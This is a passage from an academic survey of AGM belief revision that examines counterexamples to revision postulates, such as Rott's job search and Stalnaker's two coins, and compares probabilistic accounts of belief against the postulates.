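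Subexpansion fails together with Success. Suppose the scientist at Pisa firmly believes that heavy objects fall faster and has no opinion about whether it is raining in Rome. One report that weight makes no difference leaves both attitudes unchanged. Subexpansion requires her to believe that it is raining in Rome after a single report that weight makes no difference *and* it is raining in Rome. But she rejects that report as a whole, and one mistake is enough to explain it, so she has no reason to believe the part about the rain.

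R9′, DP1 and I5 fail when q is p, because they imply that a second report of p adds nothing. I4 fails because an extra report of something the agent already believes can outweigh a later report against it. I6 fails because a report of p∧q supports p again, while a report of q does not.

A report of p followed by one of ¬p adds k to every world, so the agent returns to its original ranks. DP2 fails, since it requires the agent to ignore the report of p. I7 holds, since adding p to the original beliefs keeps all of them. DP3, DP4 and Independence hold because the order of reports doesn't matter and an extra report of p only makes ¬p-worlds less plausible, which breaks any tie in favour of p.

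These entries depend on reports that carry no information beyond their content. If some reports of p are more likely in some p-worlds than in others, Inclusion and Vacuity can fail too. Even weak forms of Success need an assumption about how reports relate to the truth. Boutilier and colleagues imagine a salary survey in which people who earn $100,000 tend not to answer, and some who earn $90,000 claim to earn $100,000. Every answer of "$100,000" then makes a salary of $90,000 more plausible, although each person is more likely to report their true salary than a false one. Boutilier and colleagues therefore require a report of p to be more plausible in every p-world than in any ¬p-world, which the simple form above guarantees. Two weak forms of Success then hold. One report of p convinces an agent that does not already believe ¬p, and enough repetitions convince any agent that has not ruled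 p out.

If k is infinite, false reports are impossible, and the noisy scenario becomes the known scenario. The eight AGM postulates therefore hold if observations cannot be false, or if the agent applies the postulates only after deciding what to accept. However, none of the DP or Lehmann postulates for repeated revision in the table holds non-vacuously in all three scenarios.

### Stalnaker's objection

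Robert Stalnaker objects to Friedman and Halpern's treatment of knowledge in this scenario as something the agent can never revise. He grants that this usage is common in computer science but thinks it distorts questions in epistemology. People often take themselves to know something, act on it, and later find they were wrong. For example, Carl may see lights and people in the library, take himself to know that it is open, and then learn that the people were cleaners.

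The model cannot represent Carl's mistake, because an agent in it never mistakes a belief for knowledge. Friedman and Halpern prove that the agent believes everything it knows. Whenever it doesn't know something, it also knows that it doesn't know it. So if Carl doesn't know that the library is open, he knows, and therefore believes, that he doesn't know it. He can't also believe that he does know it, because an agent's beliefs in this system are always consistent.

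Part of the objection is to the word "knows", and replacing it with "has settled for good" answers that part. The derivations assume only that observations are true and that the agent never doubts them, so every proof still works after the change, and nobody has to accept the result as an account of knowledge.

Friedman and Halpern have a more substantial reply to cases like the cleaners. When a sensor is unreliable, they count only its reading as the observation. Carl observed that there were lights and people in the library, and that remains true after he hears about the cleaners. He only believed that the library was open. This handles the case correctly, but the full theorem deriving AGM no longer applies. It requires every consistent sentence to be observable, and Carl can now observe how the library looks but not whether it is open.

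Neither reply helps an agent that settles a question for good and gets it wrong, or one that misremembers a reading. Replacing the infinite ranks with large finite ones would let such an agent recover, but that amounts to adopting the accepted or the noisy scenario. A theory of revisable knowledge may also need to change how knowledge extends to consequences. In *Defeasible Knowledge*, Moeller (2014) argues that the possibility of further evidence defeating knowledge is in tension with principles under which people know what follows from what they know. The agent in Friedman and Halpern's model knows everything that follows from its observations.

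### Is this the scenario that AGM assumes?

Friedman and Halpern suspect that many researchers' intuitions come from thinking of observations as known, even if their postulates do not reflect it. That would explain why Success has seemed so obvious, and why it seems natural for an agent to accept any compatible input without hesitation. It does not explain the literature on repeated revision, where later inputs can contradict earlier ones. In Darwiche and Pearl's example, an expert contradicts what we thought we saw, and Lehmann wrote a postulate for an agent that learns ¬p and then p. A legislature, AGM's original application, can enact a norm and later enact its opposite. Friedman and Halpern themselves consider AGM's ability to handle a sequence such as p, ¬p, p, ¬p a strength.

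We can redescribe some of these cases to fit the model. If we first observed that the animal *looked* like a bird, the expert doesn't contradict that observation, and we still believe the animal is red because we know it is. But if we also observed only that it looked red, the model doesn't determine what we should believe until someone specifies a prior ranking that includes how looks can mislead. If we made both observations through the same bad binoculars, that ranking may well imply that we should doubt the colour. The redescription moves the hard question from the postulates to the prior, where a modeller can at least state the answer.

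*Three scenarios for the revision of epistemic states* draws a sharper conclusion from a similar starting point. It distinguishes three readings of revision according to where the agent's ordering comes from:

- The ordering comes from default rules about what is normally the case, and the input is specific information about the problem at hand. Repeated revision then "makes no sense".
- The ordering records earlier uncertain evidence, and the input is more evidence of the same kind. Repeated revision is then a way of merging evidence by priority.
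- The input is itself an ordering, which revises the old one. Repeated revision then means adding new default rules to the agent's background information.

Friedman and Halpern's scenario is closest to the default-rule reading. The prior ranking serves as the default rules, and no observation changes how it orders the worlds that remain possible. Under R9′, any sequence of observations is equivalent to a single revision by their conjunction. The circuit tester needs nothing more from a theory of repeated revision. Someone who wants to judge DP2 must instead consider an agent that can learn p and later learn ¬p, and specify how that agent should treat its earlier evidence.

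## Deciding whether an example refutes a postulate

Many objections to the postulates are short stories, like the one about the reader of a historical novel or the one about the red bird. A story describes what someone believes and what they learn, most readers agree on what that person should believe next, and the postulate requires something else. Either the postulate is wrong or the critic has translated the story into symbols badly. Since a short story leaves out most of what the people in it believe, it makes sense to rule out a bad translation first:

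1. Write down what the agent believes about its sources, including how reliable they are, whether their mistakes are connected, and why they say what they say.
2. Check that the formal input contains everything the agent learns. Someone who hears p from a friend learns p, and also learns that the friend said it.
3. Check that the case meets the postulate's own conditions, such as that the input is compatible with K.
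4. Ask whether the postulate still conflicts with the answer that seems right.

If the conflict disappears by step 3, the critic has misapplied the postulate. If it remains, the postulate is wrong for the kind of agent in the example, though it may still hold for other kinds.

### Rott's job search

Rott's 2004 counterexample is about a philosophy department that wants to hire a metaphysician. Paul, an interested outsider, expects a star in the field to get the job. He also knows three other applicants. Andrews is an excellent metaphysician but no logician. Becker is a slightly weaker metaphysician who has done some work in logic. Cortez is a brilliant logician with a thin record in metaphysics. The dean, who is honest and well informed, then tells Paul something about the outcome. Here are two ways this could go:

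- The dean says that Andrews or Becker will get the job. Paul concludes that it will be Andrews, the better metaphysician.
- The dean says that Andrews, Becker or Cortez will get the job. Paul is surprised to hear Cortez's name and infers that the department values logic. He concludes that it will be Becker, who can do both.

Both conclusions are sensible. But let p be "Andrews, Becker or Cortez will get the job" and q "Andrews or Becker will get the job". Since q entails p, p∧q is equivalent to q. After learning p, Paul expects Becker to get the job, so he already believes q. Superexpansion and Subexpansion then require K∗(p∧q) to equal K∗p, so he should also expect Becker to get the job after learning q.

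Rott directs the story at six principles of belief formation. Most of them, according to Stalnaker in *Iterated Belief Revision* (2009), are weaker than the supplementary postulates but follow from the full AGM list. The story violates each of the following conditions from this family, where r is "Cortez will get the job":

| Name | Condition | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Superexpansion | K∗(p∧q) ⊆ (K∗p)+q | Only the shorter statement leads Paul to expect Andrews. |
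| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K∗p, then (K∗p)+q ⊆ K∗(p∧q) | Only the longer statement leads him to expect Becker. |
| Cut | If q ∈ K∗p, then K∗(p∧q) ⊆ K∗p | As for Superexpansion. |
| Cautious monotony | If q ∈ K∗p, then K∗p ⊆ K∗(p∧q) | As for Subexpansion. |
| Or | K∗q ∩ K∗r ⊆ K∗(q∨r) | Learning q or learning r would lead him to rule Becker out, but q∨r leads him to expect Becker. |
| Disjunctive rationality | K∗(q∨r) ⊆ K∗q ∪ K∗r | Neither q nor r would lead him to expect Becker, but q∨r does. |

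Rott accepts that Paul learns something about the department from the dean's words, and thinks this explains why the principles fail. He compares the case to a known problem in the theory of choice. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant may order salmon when the choice is salmon or steak, then switch to steak on hearing that there are also snails, because snails on the menu are evidence that the kitchen can cook a steak.

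Stalnaker draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that if information about the source matters, the case does not meet the conditions for applying the principles, so it cannot conflict with them. In *When is an example a counterexample?*, Pacuit, Pedersen and Romeijn (2013) quote this passage with approval.

The procedure supports Stalnaker here. At step 2, the input turns out to be incomplete, because Paul also learns which names the dean chose to mention. Suppose he ranks combinations of what the dean says and who gets the job (the numbers are invented):

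| | Andrews | Becker | Cortez |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dean names Andrews and Becker | 1 | 2 | ∞ |
| The dean names all three | 3 | 2 | 3 |

If the input is the fact that the dean made the statement, Paul expects Andrews in the first row and Becker in the second. A single ranking gives both answers, so by Grove's theorem his revisions satisfy all eight postulates. The supplementary postulates no longer connect the two scenarios, because "the dean named two people" does not entail "the dean named three", even though q entails p. The same is true of the message service that mentioned the café only in the rain.

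One can also test this diagnosis by changing the source and keeping the content. Suppose Paul finds a torn notice that shows only that the new colleague's surname begins with A, B or C. He has learnt p but nothing about the department's taste for logic, so he should expect Andrews. The clash has gone, so the dean's choice of names must have caused it.

Rott's reading still has some merit. These principles were proposed for sentences like p and q, and in ordinary conversation a speaker's choice of words nearly always carries some information. If the theory excludes every such case, it covers few conversations unless someone first rewrites all the inputs as reports.

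### Stalnaker's two coins

Stalnaker offers counterexamples to DP1 and DP2, and argues that "little of substance can be said about constraints on iterated belief ..." without explicitly representing information about sources. Pacuit and colleagues analyse the counterexample to DP2.

Someone flips two fair coins and puts each in its own opaque box. Alice tells an agent that coin 1 is heads, and Bert tells the agent that coin 2 is heads. Both are reliable, and they report independently. Then Carla reports that coin 1 is tails, and Dora that coin 2 is tails. They are also independent, and are more reliable than Alice and Bert. Finally Elmer, the most reliable of all, reports that coin 1 is heads. He doesn't mention coin 2, so it seems that the agent should go back to believing that coin 1 is heads and keep believing that coin 2 is tails.

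DP2 requires a different answer. h₁ and h₂ stand for heads, t₁ and t₂ stand for tails, and E is the agent's state after hearing Alice and Bert.

1. In E, the agent believes h₁∧h₂.
2. The agent then revises by t₁∧t₂, and afterwards by h₁.
3. Since h₁ entails ¬(t₁∧t₂), DP2 applies. The agent must end up with the beliefs that it would have had if it had revised E by h₁ alone.
4. In E, the agent already believed h₁, so that revision would have changed nothing in its belief set.
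5. The agent must therefore believe h₁∧h₂, and so that coin 2 is heads.

The agent has abandoned Dora's report and gone back to Bert's, although Dora is more reliable and nobody has contradicted her. Stalnaker argues that this happens because DP2 makes an agent retract a whole piece of information when later information conflicts with any part of it. The circuit with an adder and a multiplier raised the same problem, but Jin and Thielscher's defence of DP2 in that case is less convincing when the two halves of the information come from independent witnesses.

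Pacuit and colleagues show where the unwanted belief comes from by following the agent's ranking under lexicographic revision.

| Coins 1 and 2 | At first | After Alice and Bert | After Carla and Dora | After Elmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Heads, tails | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Tails, heads | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Tails, tails | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

In the fourth column, "heads, heads" ranks ahead of both mixed results, so the agent now believes that if coin 1 is heads after all, coin 2 is too. No witness mentioned a connection between the coins. The agent acquired this belief because it treated "heads and heads" as one block, then "tails and tails" as another. To keep the coins independent, the agent would have to put "heads, tails" ahead of "heads, heads" when Carla and Dora report, but DP2 forbids that change of order.

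One could object at step 2 of the procedure that Carla and Dora supply two inputs, not one. Stalnaker treats their simultaneous reports as one input because the agent comes to believe both at the same time, but he grants that this assumption is open to question and points out that the theory has no rule about what counts as a single input. If the reports arrive separately, DP2 no longer requires the wrong answer, and lexicographic revision gives the right one. But it would be odd for an agent's beliefs about coin 2 to depend on whether Dora spoke at the same moment as Carla or a second later.

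### Putting the reports into the model

Pacuit and colleagues rebuild the case with probabilities. Each state in their model specifies which side of each coin is up and what each witness reports. Each of the four arrangements of the coins starts with probability ¼. Let γ be a small positive number. A false report from Alice or Bert is γ times as likely as a true one, a false report from Carla or Dora γ² times as likely, and a false report from Elmer γ³ times as likely. The agent changes its beliefs only by conditioning on the reports it receives.

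In one version of the model, the reports are independent. In another, Alice's and Bert's reports are correlated, and so are Carla's and Dora's, so if one report in a pair is wrong, the other is more likely to be wrong too. Each entry below is an exponent of γ, so 2 means that the arrangement is γ² times as likely as the most likely one.

| Coins 1 and 2 | Independent: after Alice and Bert | After Carla and Dora | After Elmer | Connected: after Alice and Bert | After Carla and Dora | After Elmer |
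|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Heads, tails | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Tails, heads | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Tails, tails | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

With independent reports, the agent ends up believing that one coin landed heads and the other tails, as Stalnaker wanted, while with connected reports it ends up believing that both landed heads, as DP2 requires. If γ is one tenth, the outcome the agent believes has a probability of about 90 percent in each version. The agent with connected reports is not making a mistake, because once Elmer has shown that Carla was wrong, the agent has a reason to distrust Dora.

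A third version leads to two heads even though the reports within each pair are fully independent. Carla and Dora use the same method. Elmer repeats whatever Carla says unless he suspects that something is wrong with that method, and he suspects this only if Carla and Dora are both mistaken. So when Elmer disagrees with Carla, we can infer that Dora was wrong too. Pacuit and colleagues call the numbers behind this version "rather gerrymandered".

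To connect the model with AGM, they let γ be infinitesimal (greater than 0 but smaller than every positive real number). The agent believes whatever has a probability infinitely close to 1. They prove that, with finitely many possibilities and a consistent K, the resulting revisions are exactly those that satisfy the AGM postulates. So an agent can give Stalnaker's answer about the coins and satisfy all eight postulates, as long as its inputs are reports.

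The result helps DP2 much less. Carla's saying "tails" and Elmer's saying "heads" can both happen, so reports never contradict each other in the way DP2 requires. The case therefore does not refute DP2 for an agent that revises by reports. But DP2 then places no constraint on how such an agent handles witnesses who disagree, even though the expert who corrected us about the red bird was such a witness. For an agent that revises by sentences about the coins, DP2 applies and gives the wrong answer when the witnesses are independent.

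Pacuit and colleagues complain that Stalnaker never specifies which form of independence he means. They say that a good counterexample should come "packaged for self-assembly". The complaint seems too harsh, because in a passage they quote, Stalnaker writes that if he learnt that one of the two reports was wrong, he would continue to believe the other. That rules out the connected version, in which one error makes the other more likely.

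### Can redescription save any postulate?

If a defender may always add details about the sources, no example can count against a postulate. Pacuit and colleagues recognise this danger and concede several limits to their analysis. The modeller, not the theory of revision, decides which events and reports to include, so a theory deserves little credit when the modeller chooses well. Their model is also static. It fixes every possible report and its probability in advance, and the agent only rules possibilities out. Someone who wanted a theory of how an agent changes its policy over time could fairly object that the model does not address that question.

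They also look for a principled test. In 2003, Peter Grünwald and Halpern studied when an agent can safely ignore how it came by a message. The relevant condition, known as coarsening at random, is roughly that a message is equally likely in every world in which it is true. Rott's story violates it. The dean is more likely to mention Cortez if the department values logic, and in that case Becker is more likely to get the job. When a case violates the condition, Pacuit and colleagues recommend refining the model before blaming AGM. They describe two kinds of example that would be genuine counterexamples:

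- No model, however detailed, represents the change of belief as conditioning on one of a set of mutually exclusive things that the agent could have learnt.
- The modeller has a well-motivated model and AGM still gives an unreasonable answer in it, so that any further refinement would be contrived.

The word "contrived" leaves room for judgement, as the examples in Spohn's *AGM, Ranking Theory, and the Many Ways to Cope with Examples* (2014) show. Spohn wants to keep all the AGM postulates and redescribes one counterexample after another. One of them, by Arthur Paul Pedersen, targets Superexpansion. In it, Tom, the president of a country, believes that neither country A nor country B will bomb it. His intelligence officer is competent and honest.

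- If the officer says that A will bomb, Tom still believes that B will not.
- If the officer says that B will bomb, Tom still believes that A will not.
- If the officer says that A or B or both will bomb, Tom no longer rules out that both will.

In the first two cases, Tom believes that at most one country will attack. Given the basic postulates, Superexpansion is equivalent to the condition Or in the table above, so it implies that he should believe this in the third case too. Spohn replies that by adding "or both", the officer conveys that he does not rule out a double attack. Tom trusts him, so he revises by the disjunction, which Superexpansion covers, and also gives up his belief that at most one country will attack, which it does not cover.

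A variant of the example also supports this redescription. Spohn asks what would happen if the officer said, "A will bomb, or both will." That is logically equivalent to "A will bomb", but Tom should again stop ruling out a double attack. So the wording must convey something that the proposition does not contain.

Spohn's treatment of an example by Wlodek Rabinowicz is less convincing. Someone believes on the evidence that a suspect is guilty, and then a new witness gives the suspect an alibi. This is surprising but compatible with what the person believes, and they stop believing in the suspect's guilt, contrary to Vacuity. Spohn first replies that anyone who believes in the suspect's guilt already believes that no such witness will turn up, so that Vacuity does not apply. But he also constructs a ranking that fits Rabinowicz's description, if "believing" something requires a firmness above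 5:

| | Firmness before | Firmness after |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect is guilty | 6 | 3 |
| There is no alibi | 3 | None |
| There is an alibi | None | 6 |

At first the person believes the suspect is guilty and has no belief about whether there is an alibi. Afterwards they believe there is an alibi and no longer believe the suspect is guilty. Spohn denies that this refutes Vacuity, because the postulate holds if any firmness above 0 counts as belief. But this defence gives up the claim that Vacuity holds for belief in general, since the example still refutes the postulate for people who use "believe" only for what they are fairly sure of.

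Spohn admits that "there are no clear rules for this kind of discussion", and concludes that theoretical considerations should carry more weight than examples. Yet the cases above suggest one rule, which is that a redescription should imply something about a further case, as Spohn's reply about "or both" does, and people's judgements about that case should confirm the implication. The story in which Elmer copies Carla fails this test as a reading of Stalnaker's example, since nothing in the example suggests it.

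A defender who handles a counterexample by adding sources to the belief state may also have to reword Extensionality or give up Success. In *Declarative Representation of Revision Strategies* (2000), a belief state includes where each item came from and how to weigh it. The same sentence can then have different effects when it comes from different sources, and the agent may reject new information.

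### Are the people in the examples irrational?

A defender of the postulates can also accept the description of a case but argue that the person in it revised their beliefs irrationally. Camargo argued in 2026 that AGM is a theory of rational revision, so real people may well violate the postulates, but such violations show only that those revisions are irrational.

This is a fair reply to someone who merely observes how people behave. But Rott and Stalnaker claim that the people in their stories respond well, and rebutting that claim requires an argument that doesn't assume the postulates. Such arguments exist for some violations. For example, the circular ranking of the library and the café left one input without any acceptable answer. Nobody has shown that Paul faces a comparable difficulty when he expects Andrews after one statement and Becker after the other.

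Camargo's own interpretation of AGM also explains why Paul isn't irrational. According to Camargo, a revised belief set contains what the agent believes about how things stood before the input arrived, and leaves out sentences such as "it was informed that p". The dean's choice of names gives Paul information of this kind. He differs from the AGM agent because he uses evidence that the formalism leaves out, and ignoring it would make him less rational.

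### A counterexample that survives

Stalnaker's example against DP1 has the structure of a story that Matthew Ginsberg told in 1986, which varied an old example of Quine's. *RG FormEp Session 1*, a set of seminar notes from 2026, tells a story of this kind about three composers. A friend who knows about opera tells you that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. Then you learn that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots. Your friend was wrong about either Verdi or Bizet, and you can't tell which, but you still believe that Satie is French.

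Suppose you also learn that Verdi and Satie are compatriots. Your friend made one mistake if all three are French and two if all three are Italian. Your beliefs allow that Verdi is French, so the news is compatible with them, and Vacuity requires you to conclude that all three are French. Subexpansion requires the same conclusion if you learn both facts at once, though the answer in the notes is "It depends!"

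What you should conclude depends partly on how the friend makes mistakes. If the friend is equally reliable about each composer and the mistakes are independent, one mistake is less surprising than two, and you should conclude that all three are French. If the friend tends to get Bizet and Satie wrong together, you should already have doubted that Satie was French when you learnt that Verdi and Bizet were compatriots. In both cases, a ranking gives the sensible answer and all the postulates hold.

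But suppose you have no idea how your friend's reliability about Verdi compares with their reliability about the French composers. You then call one possibility less plausible than another only if it involves all the same mistakes and at least one more. When you learn only that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots, you still believe that Satie is French, because a mistake about Satie would be an extra one. But "wrong about Verdi" and "wrong about Bizet and Satie" have no mistake in common, so you can't compare them. When you learn both facts at once, you therefore have no opinion about Satie's nationality, which violates Subexpansion.

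The procedure does not remove the conflict. The story includes everything you believe about your source, the inputs contain everything you learn, and the second fact is compatible with what you believe after the first, as Subexpansion requires. A defender could add that your friend is equally reliable about all three composers, but giving you information you don't have would change the case rather than describe it more fully. The remaining question is whether a rational agent who ranks neither of two possibilities above the other must treat them as equally plausible. Stalnaker notes that AGM requires this, and that it may be more reasonable to treat them as incomparable.

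Anyone who accepts this example also has to reconsider DP1, because Stalnaker proves that the supplementary postulates follow from DP1 together with Success, Inclusion and Vacuity. Suppose an agent learns p and then p∧q, where q is compatible with what it believes after learning p. Inclusion and Vacuity imply that its beliefs are then (K∗p)+q. DP1 requires these to be the beliefs it would have had if it had learnt p∧q at once, so K∗(p∧q) = (K∗p)+q. An agent that cannot compare your friend's possible mistakes, and so has no opinion after learning both facts at once, must therefore violate DP1 if it keeps the other three postulates.

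## Testing postulates against probability and truth

Each side in the dispute over the three composers can say that its own answer seems right. It would help to have a standard that doesn't depend on readers' intuitions about a story, and there are two candidates. If believing something means finding it probable, one can calculate whether an agent that handles its probabilities properly obeys a postulate. One can also prove which revision rules lead to the truth, if that is the purpose of revision.

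### Belief above a threshold

On the simplest view, called Lockean after John Locke, an agent believes whatever it gives a probability above a fixed threshold. When it learns p, it updates by conditioning, which means setting the probability of every world where p is false to 0 and keeping the ratios between the probabilities of the others.

For example, an agent might assign four worlds probabilities of 0.31, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.19, and believe any proposition whose probability exceeds 0.8. "One of the first three" has probability 0.81, and the only other propositions above 0.8 are those that follow from it, so the agent believes exactly these. Now the agent learns "third or fourth". This is consistent with its beliefs, so Vacuity requires it to keep its old belief and conclude that the third world is the actual one. But the agent gives up the old belief, because ruling out the first two worlds,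 which provided most of its support, has reduced its probability to 0.20/0.39, or about 0.51.

The old belief is lost even if the input is not treated as certain. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) studies an operation that raises the probability of the input only as far as the threshold. In this example, the operation leaves the old belief with a probability of about 0.61, which is still below the threshold.

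Goodman and Salow, in *Belief revision normalized*, give an example that doesn't depend on a particular threshold for belief. A bag contains either five red and five black balls or six red and four black. You draw balls one at a time, putting each back, and eventually a red ball gives you just enough evidence to believe that the bag is biased towards red. The next ball is black. This is compatible with your beliefs, since even the biased bag is 40 percent black, so Vacuity requires you to keep believing that the bag is biased. But a red ball multiplies the odds of bias by 1.2 and a black one by 0.8. Together they multiply the odds by 0.96, so the odds are now slightly lower than they were before the red ball, when you didn't yet believe the bag was biased.

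A defender of AGM can answer that threshold belief is not the kind of belief the theory describes, because it violates Closure and Consistency as well. In a fair lottery with three tickets, each ticket has a 2/3 probability of losing. An agent that believes everything with a probability of at least 2/3 believes of each ticket that it will lose, and that one will win. The four-world illustration avoids this problem only because of the numbers chosen. A fairer test of Vacuity uses rules that always give a consistent and closed belief set.

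### Beliefs that stay probable

Under Hannes Leitgeb's 2013 rule, an agent believes the strongest stable proposition and whatever follows from it. Mierzewski (2025), in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, defines a proposition as stable if its probability stays above a threshold when the agent learns anything compatible with it.

If this threshold is one half, a set of worlds is stable exactly when each world in it is more probable than all the worlds outside it together. In the illustration, "one of the first three" is stable because the third world, at 0.20, is more probable than the fourth, at 0.19. "First or second" is not stable because the second world, at 0.30, is less probable than the third and fourth together, at 0.39. So the agent starts with the same belief as before. When it learns "third or fourth", the probability of the third world rises to 0.51,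 which is above the threshold, and the agent concludes that the third world is actual, as Vacuity requires. Vacuity holds in general here, because a stable proposition remains stable after any evidence compatible with it.

But the rule violates Inclusion. Suppose the agent instead learns "one of the first three", which it already believes. Only the third world now lies outside "first or second", so that proposition becomes stable and the agent believes it. The agent has formed a new belief by learning something it already believed, which violates the condition that Rott called beyond controversy. Mierzewski notes that no plausibility ordering of worlds can represent this kind of revision.

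Leitgeb's later theory, the Humean Thesis, lets the agent choose any stable proposition as its strongest belief. The agent in the example could keep believing only "one of the first three". Goodman and Salow show that this theory satisfies the AGM postulates, but only because it lets the threshold for belief vary with the evidence in exactly the way AGM requires. The stability of beliefs at a single time therefore does not imply AGM.

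Stability is also very hard to satisfy. Suppose someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. For every n, the outcome "heads on flip n" is exactly as probable as all later outcomes together, so "heads within n flips" is never stable, and the agent can't believe that the coin will land heads within a thousand flips. The rule is also sensitive to irrelevant detail. If we also distinguish the four worlds by the toss of an unrelated coin, each splits into two halves. Each half of the third world has probability 0.10, less than the fourth world's 0.19, and the agent ends up believing nothing beyond logical truths.

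### Belief by odds

Under Leitgeb's 2013 rule, revision tracks conditioning. This means an agent reaches the same beliefs whether it conditions its probabilities on the news and then works out what to believe, or works out its beliefs first and then revises them directly. Lin and Kelly (2012), in *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning*, prove that when a question has at least three answers, no sensible rule can track conditioning and satisfy both Inclusion and Vacuity. Sensible here means that the rule never gives inconsistent beliefs, accepts a complete answer neither nearly always nor nearly never, and keeps accepting an answer as the agent's probabilities move straight towards certainty in it.

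Lin and Kelly would give up Vacuity because of examples like this one. You know that at most one of two friends, Nogot and Havit, owns a Ford. Nogot shows you car keys, so you think it likely that Nogot owns one. You think it slightly more likely that Havit owns one than that neither does. You believe that one of them owns a Ford. Then you learn that Nogot doesn't. This is compatible with your belief, since Havit may still own one, but you have lost your main reason for the belief, and it seems right to drop it.

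Under their proposed rule, an agent rejects an answer when some other answer is more than t times as probable. With t = 1.6, the agent in the four-world illustration rejects only the fourth world, because 0.31/0.19 is about 1.63. When the agent learns "third or fourth", which rules out the first world, no remaining world is probable enough to exclude the fourth, so the agent has no opinion between the two. The rule tracks conditioning because conditioning preserves the odds between the worlds that remain. The ordering of worlds that the rule needs is not a ranking, because the first world is above the fourth but the third is neither above nor below either of them.

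Odds between single answers can mislead, though. *Belief Revision from Probability* (Goodman and Salow, 2023) gives an example in which you hold a deck that is 90 percent likely to be ordinary and 10 percent likely to consist of 52 aces of spades. If the question is which deck you hold and which card you will draw, each answer that pairs the ordinary deck with a particular card has a probability of about 1.7 percent. The trick deck is more than five times as probable as any of these answers. With t = 5, Lin and Kelly's rule therefore makes you believe that you hold the trick deck, even though that is only 10 percent likely.

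### Believing the most probable answers

Goodman and Salow's own rule excludes such beliefs. The agent ranks the answers to a question from most to least probable and selects them in that order until their total probability reaches a threshold, including any that tie with the last. It believes that the true answer is among those selected. Everything it believes is therefore at least as probable as the threshold.

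Take the coin again, with a threshold of 0.99. At first, the agent believes that the coin will land heads within seven flips. The first flip lands tails. This was compatible with its beliefs, but seven more flips are now needed to reach 0.99, so the agent drops its original belief and violates Vacuity. Suppose instead that it misses the flips and learns afterwards that heads came up within the first seven. It already believed this, but the probability that heads came up within the first six has now risen from about 0.984 to 0.992, so it comes to believe that too and violates Inclusion. Goodman and Salow think this is right, since evidence for something one believed without proof can support further conclusions.

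The table compares the rules in the four-world illustration. Every agent starts by believing "one of the first three". The threshold for Goodman and Salow is set at 0.75 to show how the rules differ over Inclusion.

| | Learns "third or fourth" | Learns "first or second" | Learns "one of the first three" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGM requires | Third | First or second | One of the first three |
| Probability above 0.8 | Third or fourth | First or second | One of the first three |
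| Strongest stable proposition | Third | First | First or second |
| Lin and Kelly, odds of 1.6 | Third or fourth | First or second | One of the first three |
| Goodman and Salow | Third or fourth | First or second | First or second |

Like Friedman and Halpern, Goodman and Salow assume that an agent learns only truths and never loses them, so they regard the question of how to respond to contradictory inputs as a "pseudo-problem". Vacuity holds in Friedman and Halpern's scenario but fails in Goodman and Salow's, so this shared assumption does not settle whether Vacuity holds. Friedman and Halpern's agent admits only the most plausible worlds, whereas an agent with a probability threshold also admits less probable ones, and can exclude a world almost as probable as one it admits.

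Their rule depends on the choice of question, and some choices allow the agent to reverse a belief after compatible news. Suppose the question is only whether the deck is ordinary, and the threshold is 0.85. You start by believing that the deck is ordinary, with no opinion about which card you will draw. When you draw the ace of spades, the probability of the trick deck rises to just over 0.85, and you now believe that you have the trick deck. Goodman and Salow show that this cannot happen if news changes the odds between two answers only by ruling one of them out. They don't require that condition in general, because it can force the agent to ask a question so detailed that no answer is much more probable than the rest. For 100 flips of a fair coin, every exact sequence is equally probable, and an agent that asked which one would occur could not even believe that there will be at most 90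 heads.

### Beliefs infinitely close to certainty

One reading of belief restores nearly all of AGM. Believing only what has probability 1 would satisfy Vacuity, but ordinary conditioning could then never remove a belief. Once ¬p has probability 0, the agent has no way to condition on it. Hansson (2023), in *A Basis for AGM Revision in Bayesian Probability Revision*, allows infinitesimal probabilities. The agent believes whatever has a probability of 1 or infinitesimally less. When it learns p, it gives ¬p an infinitesimal probability δ instead of 0:

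new probability of q = (1 − δ) × P(q | p) + δ × P(q | ¬p)

If δ is greater than 0, the agent keeps a trace of what it would believe if p were false, and can return to those beliefs if a later input contradicts p.

Hansson proves that, if every consistent sentence starts with a probability above 0, the resulting belief changes are exactly those of AGM revision, except that the agent ignores a contradictory input instead of coming to believe everything. Pacuit and colleagues used infinitesimals in a similar way for the witnesses to the two coins, but their agent only ruled possibilities out, while Hansson's can also take back what it has learnt.

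Vacuity holds here because of a limit on how much learning p can increase doubt about an old belief. After the agent learns p, the probability that the belief is false is at most its earlier probability of being false divided by the probability of p. If p is compatible with the agent's beliefs, its probability is more than infinitesimal, so an infinitesimal doubt remains infinitesimal. In the four-world illustration, the initial doubt is 0.19 and the input has a probability of 0.39, so the upper limit is about 0.49, far above the 0.2 that the threshold allows.

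Hansson suggests that the model has the right structure for beliefs people treat as certain enough to reason from, not that people have infinitesimal probabilities. People do have such beliefs, but your belief that the bag is biased is not one of them. A theorist who defends Vacuity this way should not apply it to conclusions that an agent draws on barely sufficient evidence.

The next table covers the eight revision postulates for consistent inputs. For the first four rows, the inputs have positive probability and the agent asks a fixed question detailed enough to express them.

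| What the agent believes | Postulates that hold | Postulates that can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Everything above a threshold below 1 | Success, Inclusion, Extensionality, Superexpansion | Closure, Vacuity, Consistency, Subexpansion |
| The strongest stable proposition | Closure, Success, Vacuity, Consistency, Extensionality, Subexpansion | Inclusion, Superexpansion |
| What Lin and Kelly's odds rule accepts | Closure, Success, Inclusion, Consistency, Extensionality, Superexpansion | Vacuity, Subexpansion |
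| What Goodman and Salow's rule accepts | Closure, Success, Consistency, Extensionality | Inclusion, Vacuity, Superexpansion, Subexpansion |
| Everything infinitely close to certain, if no consistent sentence has probability 0 | All eight | None |

### Remembering the past and predicting the future

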